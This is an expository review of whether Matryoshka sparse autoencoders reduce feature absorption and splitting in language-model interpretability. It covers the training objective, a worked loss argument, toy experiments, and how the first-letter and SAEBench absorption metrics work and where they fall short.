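# Evidence on whether Matryoshka sparse autoencoders reduce feature absorption and splitting

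## Sparse autoencoders, general and specific features, and nested dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into learned units, called latents, that a person can interpret. Ideally, each latent responds to one recognisable property of the text, such as a female name or a word that begins with L. SAEs with many latents tend to handle general properties badly. For example, a latent for female names stops responding to particular names, or narrower latents replace it altogether. Matryoshka SAEs use a modified training objective that should prevent this.

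In December 2024, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Nabeshima, 2024) tested Matryoshka SAEs on a very small language model. About a week later, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) described the same method, developed independently under the same name. Three of these four researchers then worked with Adam Karvonen on *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which compared the method with six other SAE designs on a larger model.

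### Activations, features and latents

When a language model reads a text, each layer turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a feature, meaning some property of the input that the model keeps track of, corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. An activation vector is then roughly the sum of the directions for the features present. Networks can hold more features than their vectors have dimensions, which is called superposition. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap, and measuring along one of them also picks up a little of the others. This works as long as few features are present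 at once. Superposition also means that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition. It has an encoder, which turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of latent activations $f(x)$, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}})$$

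$$\hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offset vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, and in many designs small positive ones as well. A latent is active, or fires, on a token when its entry in $f(x)$ is above zero. If $d_i$ stands for column $i$ of the decoder matrix, which is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the second equation becomes a weighted sum:

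$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

A latent fires on a set of tokens and adds a direction to the reconstruction when it fires. The tokens and the direction can correspond to different features, and this mismatch causes much of the trouble with general features.

Training lowers the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ while limiting the number of active latents, since a description with thousands of active parts would be hard to interpret. Some designs penalize the size of the latent activations, while others cap the number that may be nonzero. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. The dictionary size, or width, is the total number of latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, with L0 between 20 and 320.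 At an L0 of 40, about one latent in 1,600 is active on an average token.

A feature is part of the language model, whereas a latent is part of the SAE. Shi and colleagues stress that a recovery method has to establish whether the two coincide. The researcher chooses the dictionary size in advance, so it is not an estimate of how many features the model has. Larger dictionaries are desirable because they give a better reconstruction and have room for finer distinctions.

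### How a general feature goes missing

Features often come in hierarchies. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) say that a child feature and a parent feature form a hierarchy if the parent is present whenever the child is. For example, "Lily" implies "female name", and "comma" implies "punctuation mark", but not the other way round.

An experiment by Nabeshima shows most clearly what happens to such a pair as the dictionary grows. It used a series of ordinary SAEs, from 30 to 10,000 latents, trained on a four-layer model of simple children's stories. The 300-latent SAE had a latent that fired on female names and on words like "she", "her" and "girl". The 1,000-latent SAE had a nearly identical latent, but it often failed to fire on "Lily" and "Sue". Other latents fired on those tokens instead, one for Sue and one for Lily and a few similar names such as Lila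 and Luna.

This is feature absorption, a term that Chanin and colleagues coined. The general latent still exists, and a description such as "fires on female names" still looks right to anyone who inspects its strongest examples, but the latent does not fire on some female names. The SAE still reconstructs "Lily" correctly because the decoder direction of the Lily latent now includes the "female" direction. But a researcher who looks only at which latents fire would conclude that the model does not represent Lily as a female name. This is a serious defect for someone who wants to use a latent as a detector, say for biased or deceptive behaviour, because the latent's description gives no indication of which cases it will miss.

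Feature splitting goes further and leaves no general latent. When Nabeshima looked in an ordinary 25,000-latent SAE for the closest match to the old female-words latent, it fired only on variants of "she". Bussmann and colleagues describe a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for question marks, periods and commas. Each narrow latent may be accurate for its own cases, but the dictionary no longer has a single latent for punctuation marks, even though the language model may well represent them with a single feature. The general direction remains only as part of each narrow latent's decoder direction.

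Absorption and splitting look the same on a single token. On "Lily", for example, only a Lily latent fires in either case. The difference shows up on other female names. If some latent fires on most female names but not on "Lily", that is absorption; if no latent fires on female names in general, the feature has split. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Chanin and colleagues call any division of one latent into narrower ones "splitting" and treat absorption as a harmful variety of it. They also note that a split can be harmless. In one SAE they found separate latents for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and with a capital "L". Both were easy to identify, and for some purposes such a pair might be more useful than a single "starts with L" latent. Nabeshima uses "fragmentation" for the case in which the abstract latent disappears entirely.

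Feature composition occurs when an SAE fuses independent concepts, with no hierarchy between them, into a single latent. The standard example is a latent for "red triangle", since things can be red without being triangles and triangles without being red. To represent ten colours and ten shapes, an SAE could use twenty latents and fire two for each coloured shape, or use a hundred latents, one for each combination, and fire only one. The second solution is sparser, and a large dictionary has room for it. In the children's stories, a composed latent might fire only on female names inside quotation marks, while neither "female name" nor "word in quotes" has its own latent. Composition differs in kind from the other two failures, because a latent for Lily at least corresponds to something the model plausibly represents, whereas "red triangle" may not correspond to anything the model represents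 as a unit.

A latent can involve both parent features and composition. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda mention a latent for "Einstein" whose decoder direction might contain "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Einstein implies each of the three, so they are parents, but they are also largely independent of each other, so a latent that bundles them is a composition too.

All three failures let an SAE reach the same reconstruction with fewer active latents, so training for sparsity encourages them, and a larger dictionary offers more opportunities for each. A small ordinary SAE can represent "female name" but has no room for Lily, while a large one represents Lily but no longer represents "female name" cleanly. A common answer is to train SAEs of several sizes, but this takes a lot of compute and doesn't settle which size to use at which layer. It also fails when a computation in the language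 model uses a general and a specific feature at the same place, since no single ordinary SAE may contain both.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE puts the small dictionaries inside the large one. The name comes from the Russian nesting dolls by way of Matryoshka representation learning, a technique by Aditya Kusupati and colleagues for training embedding vectors whose first part is usable without the rest. In the SAE version the latents have a fixed order, and training asks several prefixes of that order (the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on) to reconstruct the activation vector alone. Write $\hat{x}_m$ for the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents:

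$$\hat{x}_m = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The loss adds up the errors of all the prefixes in a chosen set $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term, weighted by $\alpha$, is a standard addition unrelated to nesting. It trains latents that have stopped firing on whatever the reconstruction has missed. Without this term, and with only the full dictionary in $\mathcal{M}$, the formula reduces to the reconstruction error of an ordinary SAE.

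Bussmann and colleagues used five prefixes for Gemma-2-2B. Each prefix contains the ones before it, so a latent near the front takes part in more reconstructions than one near the back.

| Prefix size | Latents it adds | Reconstructions in which the added latents take part |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 5 |
| 6,144 | 4,096 | 4 |
| 14,336 | 8,192 | 3 |
| 30,720 | 16,384 | 2 |
| 65,536 | 34,816 | 1 |

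The five reconstruction errors are weighted equally. The first 2,048 latents therefore have to reconstruct every token's activation as well as they can on their own, which favours broad and frequent features, while the last 34,816 only have to improve on the earlier latents' reconstruction. The extra reconstructions lengthened training by about half.

These SAEs enforce sparsity with BatchTopK. The older TopK rule keeps the $K$ largest latent activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole training batch, $K$ times as many as there are tokens. With 2,048 tokens in a batch and $K$ at 40, it keeps 81,920 activations, and complicated tokens can use many more of them than simple ones. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this rule, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch.

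The SAE selects the active latents once, from all the latents together, before it computes any partial reconstruction. The inner dictionaries (the smaller prefixes) therefore have no sparsity budget of their own, and the early latents can take up a large share of the common budget. In the SAE that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda trained in 2024, which had 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, the first 2,304 latents accounted for about two-thirds of the activity.

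An ordinary BatchTopK SAE is a Matryoshka SAE with a single prefix, the full dictionary, so it is the natural baseline. Bussmann and colleagues took their baselines from the collection published with SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs. They trained the Matryoshka SAEs on the same data in the same order and with the same hyperparameters, so differences between the two should come mostly from the nesting.

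The two original versions differed in how they chose the prefixes. For each batch, Nabeshima used the complete SAE and nine prefixes drawn at random from a distribution that favours short lengths. That version also reordered the latents during training, moving those that contributed most to the reconstruction towards the front, though Nabeshima later lost confidence that the reordering helped. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda used five fixed prefixes and let training determine the order of the latents. They expected fixed sizes to make training more stable, but said random ones might have an advantage. With fixed boundaries, a parent and a child in the same block of latents always appear together, so the nesting does not protect the parent. Random boundaries can fall between them, although Nabeshima noted that they rarely will when the two latents are close in the order. The joint paper used fixed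 prefixes for Gemma-2-2B because they scored slightly better on its evaluations.

Two efforts arrived at the same design on different models and with different sparsity rules, so the early results were at least not an accident of one person's code. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not settle how well the method works at scale, including whether general latents keep firing on all the cases they should as the dictionary grows. The inner dictionaries are small SAEs, and small SAEs are prone to feature hedging, in which a latent mixes in parts of correlated features that have no latent. A general latent among the first 2,048 might also stay in place but fail to fire on some cases that the 63,488 later latents capture instead.

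## Why sparsity rewards absorption and why nesting should remove the reward

The argument that nesting prevents holes in general latents rests on the training loss. When a "Lily" latent absorbs the direction for female names, the general latent can stay silent on that token. The SAE then reconstructs the token as well as before with one active latent instead of two, so the hole improves any objective that limits activity. An inner dictionary, however, is too small to hold a latent for every specific feature like "Lily". If the general latent is silent and the specific one is missing, the inner reconstruction lacks the general direction, and the Matryoshka loss includes that error. Nesting works if this added error outweighs the benefit of lower activity.

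### The saving from a hole

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty for a pair of features. They assume that feature directions have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present. The parent $f_1$ occurs alone on a share $p_{10}$ of the inputs and together with the child $f_2$ on a share $p_{11}$. The child never occurs alone. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent activations.

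The proof compares a family of SAEs that differ in a single number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With ReLU for the function that replaces negative values with zero, the activations of the parent latent and the child latent are

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((f_1-\delta f_2)\cdot x\big), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(f_2\cdot x)$$

and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = z_1 f_1 + z_2\,(f_2 + \delta f_1)$$

At $\delta = 0$ each latent tracks its own feature. As $\delta$ grows, the parent latent's encoder subtracts more of the child, and the child latent's decoder direction takes in the same amount of the parent. On an input with only the parent, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, which gives back $f_1$ exactly. On an input with both features, $z_1 = 1-\delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, so

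$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$$

The terms in $\delta$ cancel. Reconstruction is perfect at every value of $\delta$, and only the penalty can tell these SAEs apart. The expected sum of the two activations is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

which falls at the constant rate $p_{11}$ as $\delta$ rises. The loss is therefore lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the parent latent is silent whenever the child is present. That is complete absorption.

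The proof also gives a path from the faithful code to the absorbing one along which the loss steadily falls, so gradient descent has no barrier to cross. As Chanin and colleagues acknowledge, the proof compares only SAEs of this one form, so it does not establish that training takes this path. It also lets the child's decoder direction grow longer without penalty. SAEs with an L1 penalty usually hold every decoder direction at length 1, because training could otherwise escape the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Under that rule the child latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the total activity on an input with both features falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1. The loss therefore decreases less, but it still decreases along the whole path.

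Perpendicular directions are not essential either. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that every local optimum of L1 dictionary learning must meet, without assuming anything about how the data arise. L1 dictionary learning is an idealised SAE with no encoder, in which training sets each latent activation directly. At a local optimum, no latent fires only when another is active, unless their directions coincide. At unit strength, a parent latent and a child latent add 2 to the L1 penalty, while a single latent pointing along the sum of their directions adds the length of that sum, which is below 2 unless the directions are identical. Since the child never occurs alone, the merged latent can replace the child latent on every input. Absorption and splitting both produce a stable code because they turn overlapping categories, such as "dog" and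 "labrador", into exclusive ones, such as "any other dog" and "labrador".

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and found no violations among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or about 14 million pairs. When the same SAE processed French Wikipedia or computer code, which differ from its training text, violations appeared, and they tended to be hierarchical. On its own training data, then, an SAE near its optimum will not contain a parent latent and a child latent that fire together in the way the features do, even if the language model represents both features, so the absence of such a pair is weak evidence about the model. However, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and a real encoder may keep an SAE from reaching the optimum they describe.

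*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that hierarchies produce absorbing codes that are partial minima of the training loss, meaning that adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss. An SAE that reaches such a code may well stay there. In the paper's example, one latent fires on Border Collies and another fires on three other breeds.

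### Absorption in small simulations

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. Their first data set had four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, and the SAE had four latents. Feature 0 was present on 25% of the inputs and each of the others on 5%. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, still on 5% of the inputs. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing on those inputs, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became a combination of both features. The other two latents still represented one feature each. Since only the pattern of co-occurrence had changed, the hierarchy caused the absorption.

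Sometimes the parent latent is only partly suppressed, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. In one variant, the strength of feature 0 varied slightly from input to input. A child latent that carries a fixed amount of the parent's direction cannot follow this variation, so the parent latent fired weakly to correct for it. With both features at strength 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at 0.22, where a faithful code would have the parent latent at 1. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, the parent latent did not fire. These values fit a child latent that supplies about 0.78 of the parent's direction, with the parent latent making up any shortfall. Chanin and colleagues also found partial absorption when the hierarchy was only approximate. Feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of its cases, and the parent latent still fired at only 0.67 when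 both were present. Absorption therefore does not need a strict implication, which matters because few pairs of concepts in ordinary text are likely to satisfy one.

BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they still reward absorption because they fix the average number of active latents per input. Using fewer latents for one pair of features leaves more for reconstructing others. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents per input on data with twelve features. Ten of these occurred independently with probability 0.15, the parent occurred with probability 0.4, and the child was present in 60% of the parent's cases. Inputs therefore contained 2.14 features on average, slightly more than the SAE could represent with one latent each. Absorbing the parent into the child reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit.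 The trained SAE showed a clear absorption pattern.

### What an inner dictionary adds

An example with invented numbers shows how nesting affects absorption. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for a parent feature and a child feature. The parent occurs alone on 15% of inputs, both occur on 5%, and neither occurs on the other 80%. In the faithful code, the parent latent fires on all 20% of inputs that contain the parent, and the child latent adds $d_2$. In the absorbing code, the parent latent fires only when the parent occurs alone, and the child latent adds $d_1 + d_2$.

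| | Faithful code | Absorbing code |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent fires on | 20% of inputs | 15% of inputs |
| Child latent fires on | 5% of inputs | 5% of inputs |
| Average number of active latents | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Expected squared error, both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Expected squared error, parent latent only | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Loss with the inner dictionary included | $0.05 + 0.25\lambda$ | $0.10 + 0.20\lambda$ |

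An ordinary SAE has both latents and reconstructs perfectly with or without absorption, but absorption reduces the average number of active latents per input by 0.05. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, the absorbing code has a lower loss for every positive $\lambda$.

Nesting adds an inner dictionary that contains only the parent latent. On an input with both features, a whole parent latent reconstructs $d_1$ and misses $d_2$, for a squared error of 1. A parent latent with the hole reconstructs nothing and misses $d_1 + d_2$, for a squared error of 2. These inputs make up 5% of the total, so the average inner errors are 0.05 and 0.10. If the loss applies the sparsity penalty once, to the full set of active latents, the faithful code has the lower loss when $0.05 + 0.25\lambda < 0.10 + 0.20\lambda$, or $\lambda < 1$.

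The child's frequency drops out of this condition because a rarer child reduces the error from the hole and the sparsity saving in the same proportion. The condition then depends only on how $\lambda$ compares with the squared strength of the parent feature, which is 1 here. The same comparison determines whether an ordinary SAE represents the parent on the 15% of inputs where it occurs alone, since firing the latent removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of $\lambda$. In this example, at least, nesting protects the parent latent at any penalty for which the latent is worth having.

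The result depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. If the loss penalizes each prefix separately, it counts the saving from absorption twice, and the threshold falls to $\lambda < 1/2$. With an L1 penalty, a little absorption survives. In the family of SAEs from the proof, the inner error on inputs with both features is $1 + \delta^2$, which barely changes for small $\delta$, while the penalty falls linearly with $\delta$. The total loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the parent latent would fire at 0.95 of its full strength when the child is present, instead of dropping to zero. BatchTopK has no $\lambda$, but each activation of the parent latent takes up a place in the batch's budget, and the value of whatever it displaces plays the same role.

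With more than two prefixes, the protection against absorption also depends on the child's position. In the design for Gemma-2-2B, a parent among the first 2,048 latents and a child among the last 34,816 appear together only in the final reconstruction, so the hole in the parent raises the error in the other four. If the child is in the second block, only one reconstruction has the parent without the child, and the protection is a quarter as strong.

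The argument also depends on the parent reaching the inner dictionary before the child does. Suppose that in the example the child has strength $m$ instead of 1, and that the inner dictionary has room for one latent. A whole parent latent leaves an error of $0.05m^2$ because it misses the child. A merged latent that fires only on inputs with both features leaves an error of 0.15, from the inputs with the parent alone. Once $m$ exceeds about 1.73, the merged latent leaves less error. The parent latent then has to come later in the order, where it need not fire on inputs that the merged latent already covers, so the Matryoshka SAE learns an absorbing code. General features are usually much more frequent than any one of their children, which makes this outcome less likely, but a strong or common child could cause it.

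Similar reasoning applies to splitting. Suppose ten punctuation marks each appear on 1% of tokens, and every such token contains a shared "punctuation" direction and a direction of its own, both of length 1. An ordinary SAE with ten latents to spare can give each mark its own latent, without a general one. An inner dictionary with one latent to spare would reduce its expected error by 0.10 with a general punctuation latent and by only 0.02 with a comma latent, so training favors the general one. With ten to spare, the inner dictionary could split the concept itself, so the protection depends on the inner dictionary being small relative to the number of children. An ordinary SAE can keep splitting concepts as it grows. Dorrell shows that, given enough latents, L1 dictionary learning has an optimal solution with one latent per data point. Fixing the size of the inner dictionaries keeps their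 latents general however large the whole dictionary becomes.

### A test on twenty features

Bussmann and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with a deeper hierarchy. They arranged binary features in a tree and gave each one its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. The root of the tree is always present and doesn't count as a feature. Each feature occurs with a set probability when its parent is present and never otherwise, and the input is the sum of the directions present. On these data they trained a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE for 40,000 steps, each with 20 latents, one for every feature. For each batch, the Matryoshka SAE's loss covered ten sampled prefixes, with the full dictionary always included. The loss included both the squared error and an L1 penalty for every prefix, which is the less favourable of the two ways to apply the sparsity penalty.

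In the standard SAE, the parent latents stopped firing when their children fired. Parent and child decoder directions were highly similar, as expected if the child latents had absorbed the parents' directions. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents kept firing regardless of which children were present. Its decoder directions matched the true feature directions one to one, apart from small similarities between latents and other features.

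An experiment of this size can show that the mechanism works when its premises hold, because the researchers built those premises into the data. The hierarchy is strict, the dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are features, and the 20 feature directions fit into 20 dimensions without superposition. Training also adjusted the Matryoshka SAE's sparsity penalty to match the true average of 1.2338 active features per input. For a language model, nobody knows the number of features or the right L0, and an SAE with a wrong setting for either may behave differently. Ten random prefixes also divide 20 latents much more finely than five fixed ones divide 65,536, so parents and children in the toy model rarely share all their reconstructions. If the Matryoshka SAE had failed under these conditions, there would have been little reason to try it on a language model, but we can't infer much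 from its success about how much absorption remains there.

### Whether inner dictionaries learn clean parents

The small off-diagonal similarities point to the weakest premise in the argument, that an inner dictionary without room for the children learns only the parent feature. In the example with 15% and 5%, the faithful code has a lower nested loss than the absorbing code, but a third code does better than both. Tilting the parent latent about nine degrees from $d_1$ towards $d_2$, and adjusting the child latent to match, lowers the sum of the inner and outer squared errors from 0.05 to about 0.042 without changing the number of active latents. The tilted latent captures part of the child that the inner reconstruction would otherwise miss, which reduces the inner error by more than it increases the full reconstruction's error on inputs with the parent alone. The nested loss is therefore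 lowest when the parent latent has some of the child mixed in, which is feature hedging.

A more formal treatment, *HiPACE*, has the same gap. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate how high the sparsity penalty must be before one shared parent direction gives a lower loss than separate latents for the children. They call that outcome absorption, although it replaces the children and leaves no hole in the parent. Their threshold for Matryoshka training holds only if the single latent in the smallest inner dictionary aligns with the parent. This alignment does not follow from the loss, because in their model the average activation vector contains the parent's direction and a smaller amount of every child's. They state it as an additional assumption.

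The tilt is smaller when the child accompanies the parent less often. If the child occurred on 1% of the inputs and the parent alone on 19%, the best tilt in the example would shrink from nine degrees to about one and a half. A single rare child such as "Lily" would therefore barely distort a latent for female names. But a general feature in a language model can have hundreds of children outside the inner dictionary, and its latent can tilt slightly towards all of them at once.

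## How absorption is measured with the first-letter task

Researchers can check every latent against the true features in artificial data, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features. A test of absorption in a language model therefore needs a general feature that anyone can verify token by token. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word, which can be labelled from the spelling without human judgement. First letters also provide a strict hierarchy with 26 parents. The token "short" always begins with S, so a latent that fires only on "short" is a possible child of a "starts with S" latent. The test also requires the language model to represent the feature. Gemma-2-2B names first letters accurately for both short and long tokens, although it spells whole words less accurately as they get longer.

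### The 2024 absorption rate

The metric grew out of one case in an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words that begin with S. It fired on most such tokens but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead. To test whether the "short" latent also represented the first letter, Chanin and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds one direction in activation space for a property, here "starts with S". They compared the probe's direction with each latent's decoder direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. The "short" latent's cosine with the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

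The researchers then ran an ablation experiment to test whether the language model used that part of the latent. They gave the model worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unfinished line for "short". When they set the "short" latent to zero, the model's preference for S dropped sharply, and no other latent had a comparable effect. Setting the latent to zero made almost no difference when they had first removed the probe's direction from it.

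The 2024 procedure turns this check into a count for each letter:

1. Train a linear probe for the letter on 80% of the tokens and keep the other 20% for testing. The tokens consist of English letters with an optional leading space.
2. Choose the main latents by k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only the $k$ most relevant latents. Start with one latent and add the next if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision, the share of positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases found.
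3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires. If a letter has more than 200 of them, draw 200 at random.
4. For each of these tokens, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter changes when each latent goes to zero. The preference is the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25.
5. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

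The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The F1 rule in step 2 keeps harmless splitting from being counted as absorption. For the SAE with separate latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L", adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. Both therefore count as main latents, and a token on which either fires is not a miss. Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting examples, but they expected similar results for F1 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05, cosine thresholds from 0 to 0.05, and margins from 0.5 to 3.0.

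They also thought the rate was probably an underestimate. A token doesn't count if its main latent fires at even a tenth of its usual strength, or if two absorbing latents have similar effects. The ablation step also limits the measurement to the first two-thirds of the model's layers. The letter information starts at the token being tested, but the model answers at the end of the prompt. Around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, attention moves the information there. After that, changing the activation at the original token has almost no effect on the answer, so the measured rate would fall to zero even if absorption were as common as before.

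### The SAEBench score

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) replaced the ablation with a geometric comparison that works at every layer. Chanin and Demian Till implemented this version, which also covers cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents absorb the feature at once. Manual inspection had found that such cases made up most of the absorption in some SAEs.

The benchmark trains one probe per letter and selects the main latents by the same 0.03 rule, up to a maximum of ten. It then gives each test token a score between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the probe's direction and $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$, both with length 1. The amount of the letter direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction is $f_i(x)\,d_i\cdot p$. Three totals enter the score:

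$$R = x\cdot p, \qquad M = \sum_{i\in\text{main}} f_i(x)\,d_i\cdot p, \qquad A = \sum_{i\in\text{absorbing}} f_i(x)\,d_i\cdot p$$

$R$ is the amount of the letter direction in the model's own activation, $M$ is the main latents' contribution, and $A$ is the contribution of absorbing latents. A latent qualifies as absorbing if it is not a main latent, its contribution is positive, and its cosine with the probe reaches a set threshold. A token gets a score above zero only under three conditions:

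- The probe classifies its first letter correctly.
- The main latents supply less than the full amount, so $M < R$.
- The absorbing latents supply at least a minimum share $\tau$ of the full amount, so $A/R \ge \tau$.

The score is then

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A+M}$$

and the SAE's overall result is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues set the minimum share $\tau$ to 0 and the cosine threshold to −1, the lowest possible cosine. They also allowed as many absorbing latents as the dictionary contains. With these settings, any latent outside the main set that makes a positive contribution, however small, counts as absorbing.

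Suppose the activation for "short" has a projection of 10 on the S probe, of which the main latent supplies 3 and other latents supply 6. The token qualifies because 3 is less than 10 and any positive share from the other latents is enough. Its score is $6/(6+3) = 0.67$. If the main latent supplies 9 for "stone" and the others supply 0.5, that token also qualifies, with a score of $0.5/9.5 = 0.05$, even though the main latent works almost perfectly on it.

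The SAEBench score differs most clearly from the 2024 rate on partial absorption. For the simulated input on which the parent latent fired at only 0.22, the SAEBench score would be 0.78 if the probe pointed along the parent's direction. Under the 2024 rule, this input would not count as absorption because the parent latent fired.

### What the loose settings let in

Unrelated latents can raise the score by chance. In Gemma-2-2B's activation space, which has about 2,300 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. Suppose the main latent has a cosine of 0.6 with the probe, roughly like the S latent above, and 40 unrelated latents fire alongside it. About 20 of them have a positive cosine, averaging 0.017, and only those enter $A$. If they fire as strongly as the main latent, the token scores about 0.36 without any absorption. If they fire a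 tenth as strongly, it scores about 0.05. The negative overlaps offset the positive ones in the full reconstruction, so $R$ would exceed $M$ on only about half of such tokens, which roughly halves the average score.

Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0, where more latents are active. Chance overlaps should produce the opposite trend, so they are probably not the main cause of high scores. They could still account for much of a score near zero.

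The score is also inconsistent when reconstruction is poor. If the main latents are silent and the others supply only 0.1 of a projection of 10, the token gets the maximum score of 1, although the SAE has lost the letter rather than moved it elsewhere. If the main latents supply 3 and the others 0.1, the score is only 0.03, although the SAE has lost more than two-thirds of the letter direction. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct somewhat worse than BatchTopK SAEs at the same sparsity, so a low absorption score for a Matryoshka SAE could come partly from missing letter information.

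False positives do not affect the score, because each token counts only toward its own first letter. An S latent that also fires on many words beginning with T could still have a perfect absorption score. Choosing the main latents by F1 gives some protection, since F1 drops when a latent fires on the wrong tokens, but the choice is limited to the latents the SAE has.

### Full and fractional absorption

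The average of these token scores is often called mean or fractional absorption. Some papers also report full absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) defines it as the share of cases in which all main latents fall below an activation threshold while another latent explains a substantial part of the letter's representation. Five invented tokens, each with a projection of 10 on its probe, show how much the two measures can differ.

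| Main latents supply | Other latents supply | Fractional score | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 | no |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | no |
| 0 | 9, from one latent | 1.00 | yes |
| 0 | 0.1, from several latents | 1.00 | no |
| 10.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no |

Mean fractional absorption for these tokens is 0.54, while full absorption is 20%. Karvonen and colleagues report one minus the fractional score, so that higher is better, and their score here would be 0.46. The 2024 rate resembles full absorption, but it depends on ablation effects, which can't be calculated from the projections in the table.

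No fixed factor converts one absorption measure into another, and different measures can even rank two SAEs differently. Dalili and Mahdavi found mean absorption of 66.1% and full absorption of 17.0% for an SAE trained on Mistral-7B, compared with 25.3% and 21.4% for their BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 small.

Full absorption and the 2024 rate measure how often a latent fails to fire, which matters to someone using it as a detector. Fractional absorption also counts tokens where the latent fires but carries less of the feature than it should. A mean fractional absorption of 0.05 could come from full absorption on one token in twenty, or from a main latent that fires on every token and supplies 95% of the letter direction. Chanin and colleagues considered neither approach better for every purpose, but when testing whether the SAE's latents work as classifiers, they preferred to count only tokens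 where the main latent doesn't fire.

### The limits of spelling

Both metrics test only the 26 first letters. Under the SAEBench rules, an SAE with 65,536 latents has at most 260 main latents, and the score covers other latents only where they absorb a letter. First letters are also unusual parent features because most are frequent and each has a great many single-word children. Frequent parents are most likely to reach the smallest inner dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE, where nesting protects them best. Results on letters may therefore overstate how well nesting protects a rarer general feature, such as one for legal terms.

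The probe's direction is only an estimate of the model's own feature. The probes are trained with logistic regression, which favours any direction that helps separate S words from other words. If a frequent S word contributes to the probe's direction, that word's latent will have a positive cosine similarity with the probe even if the latent has absorbed nothing. The 2024 procedure guards against this with ablation. SAEBench has no causal check, so its score measures where the SAE stores the probe's direction, whether or not the model uses that direction.

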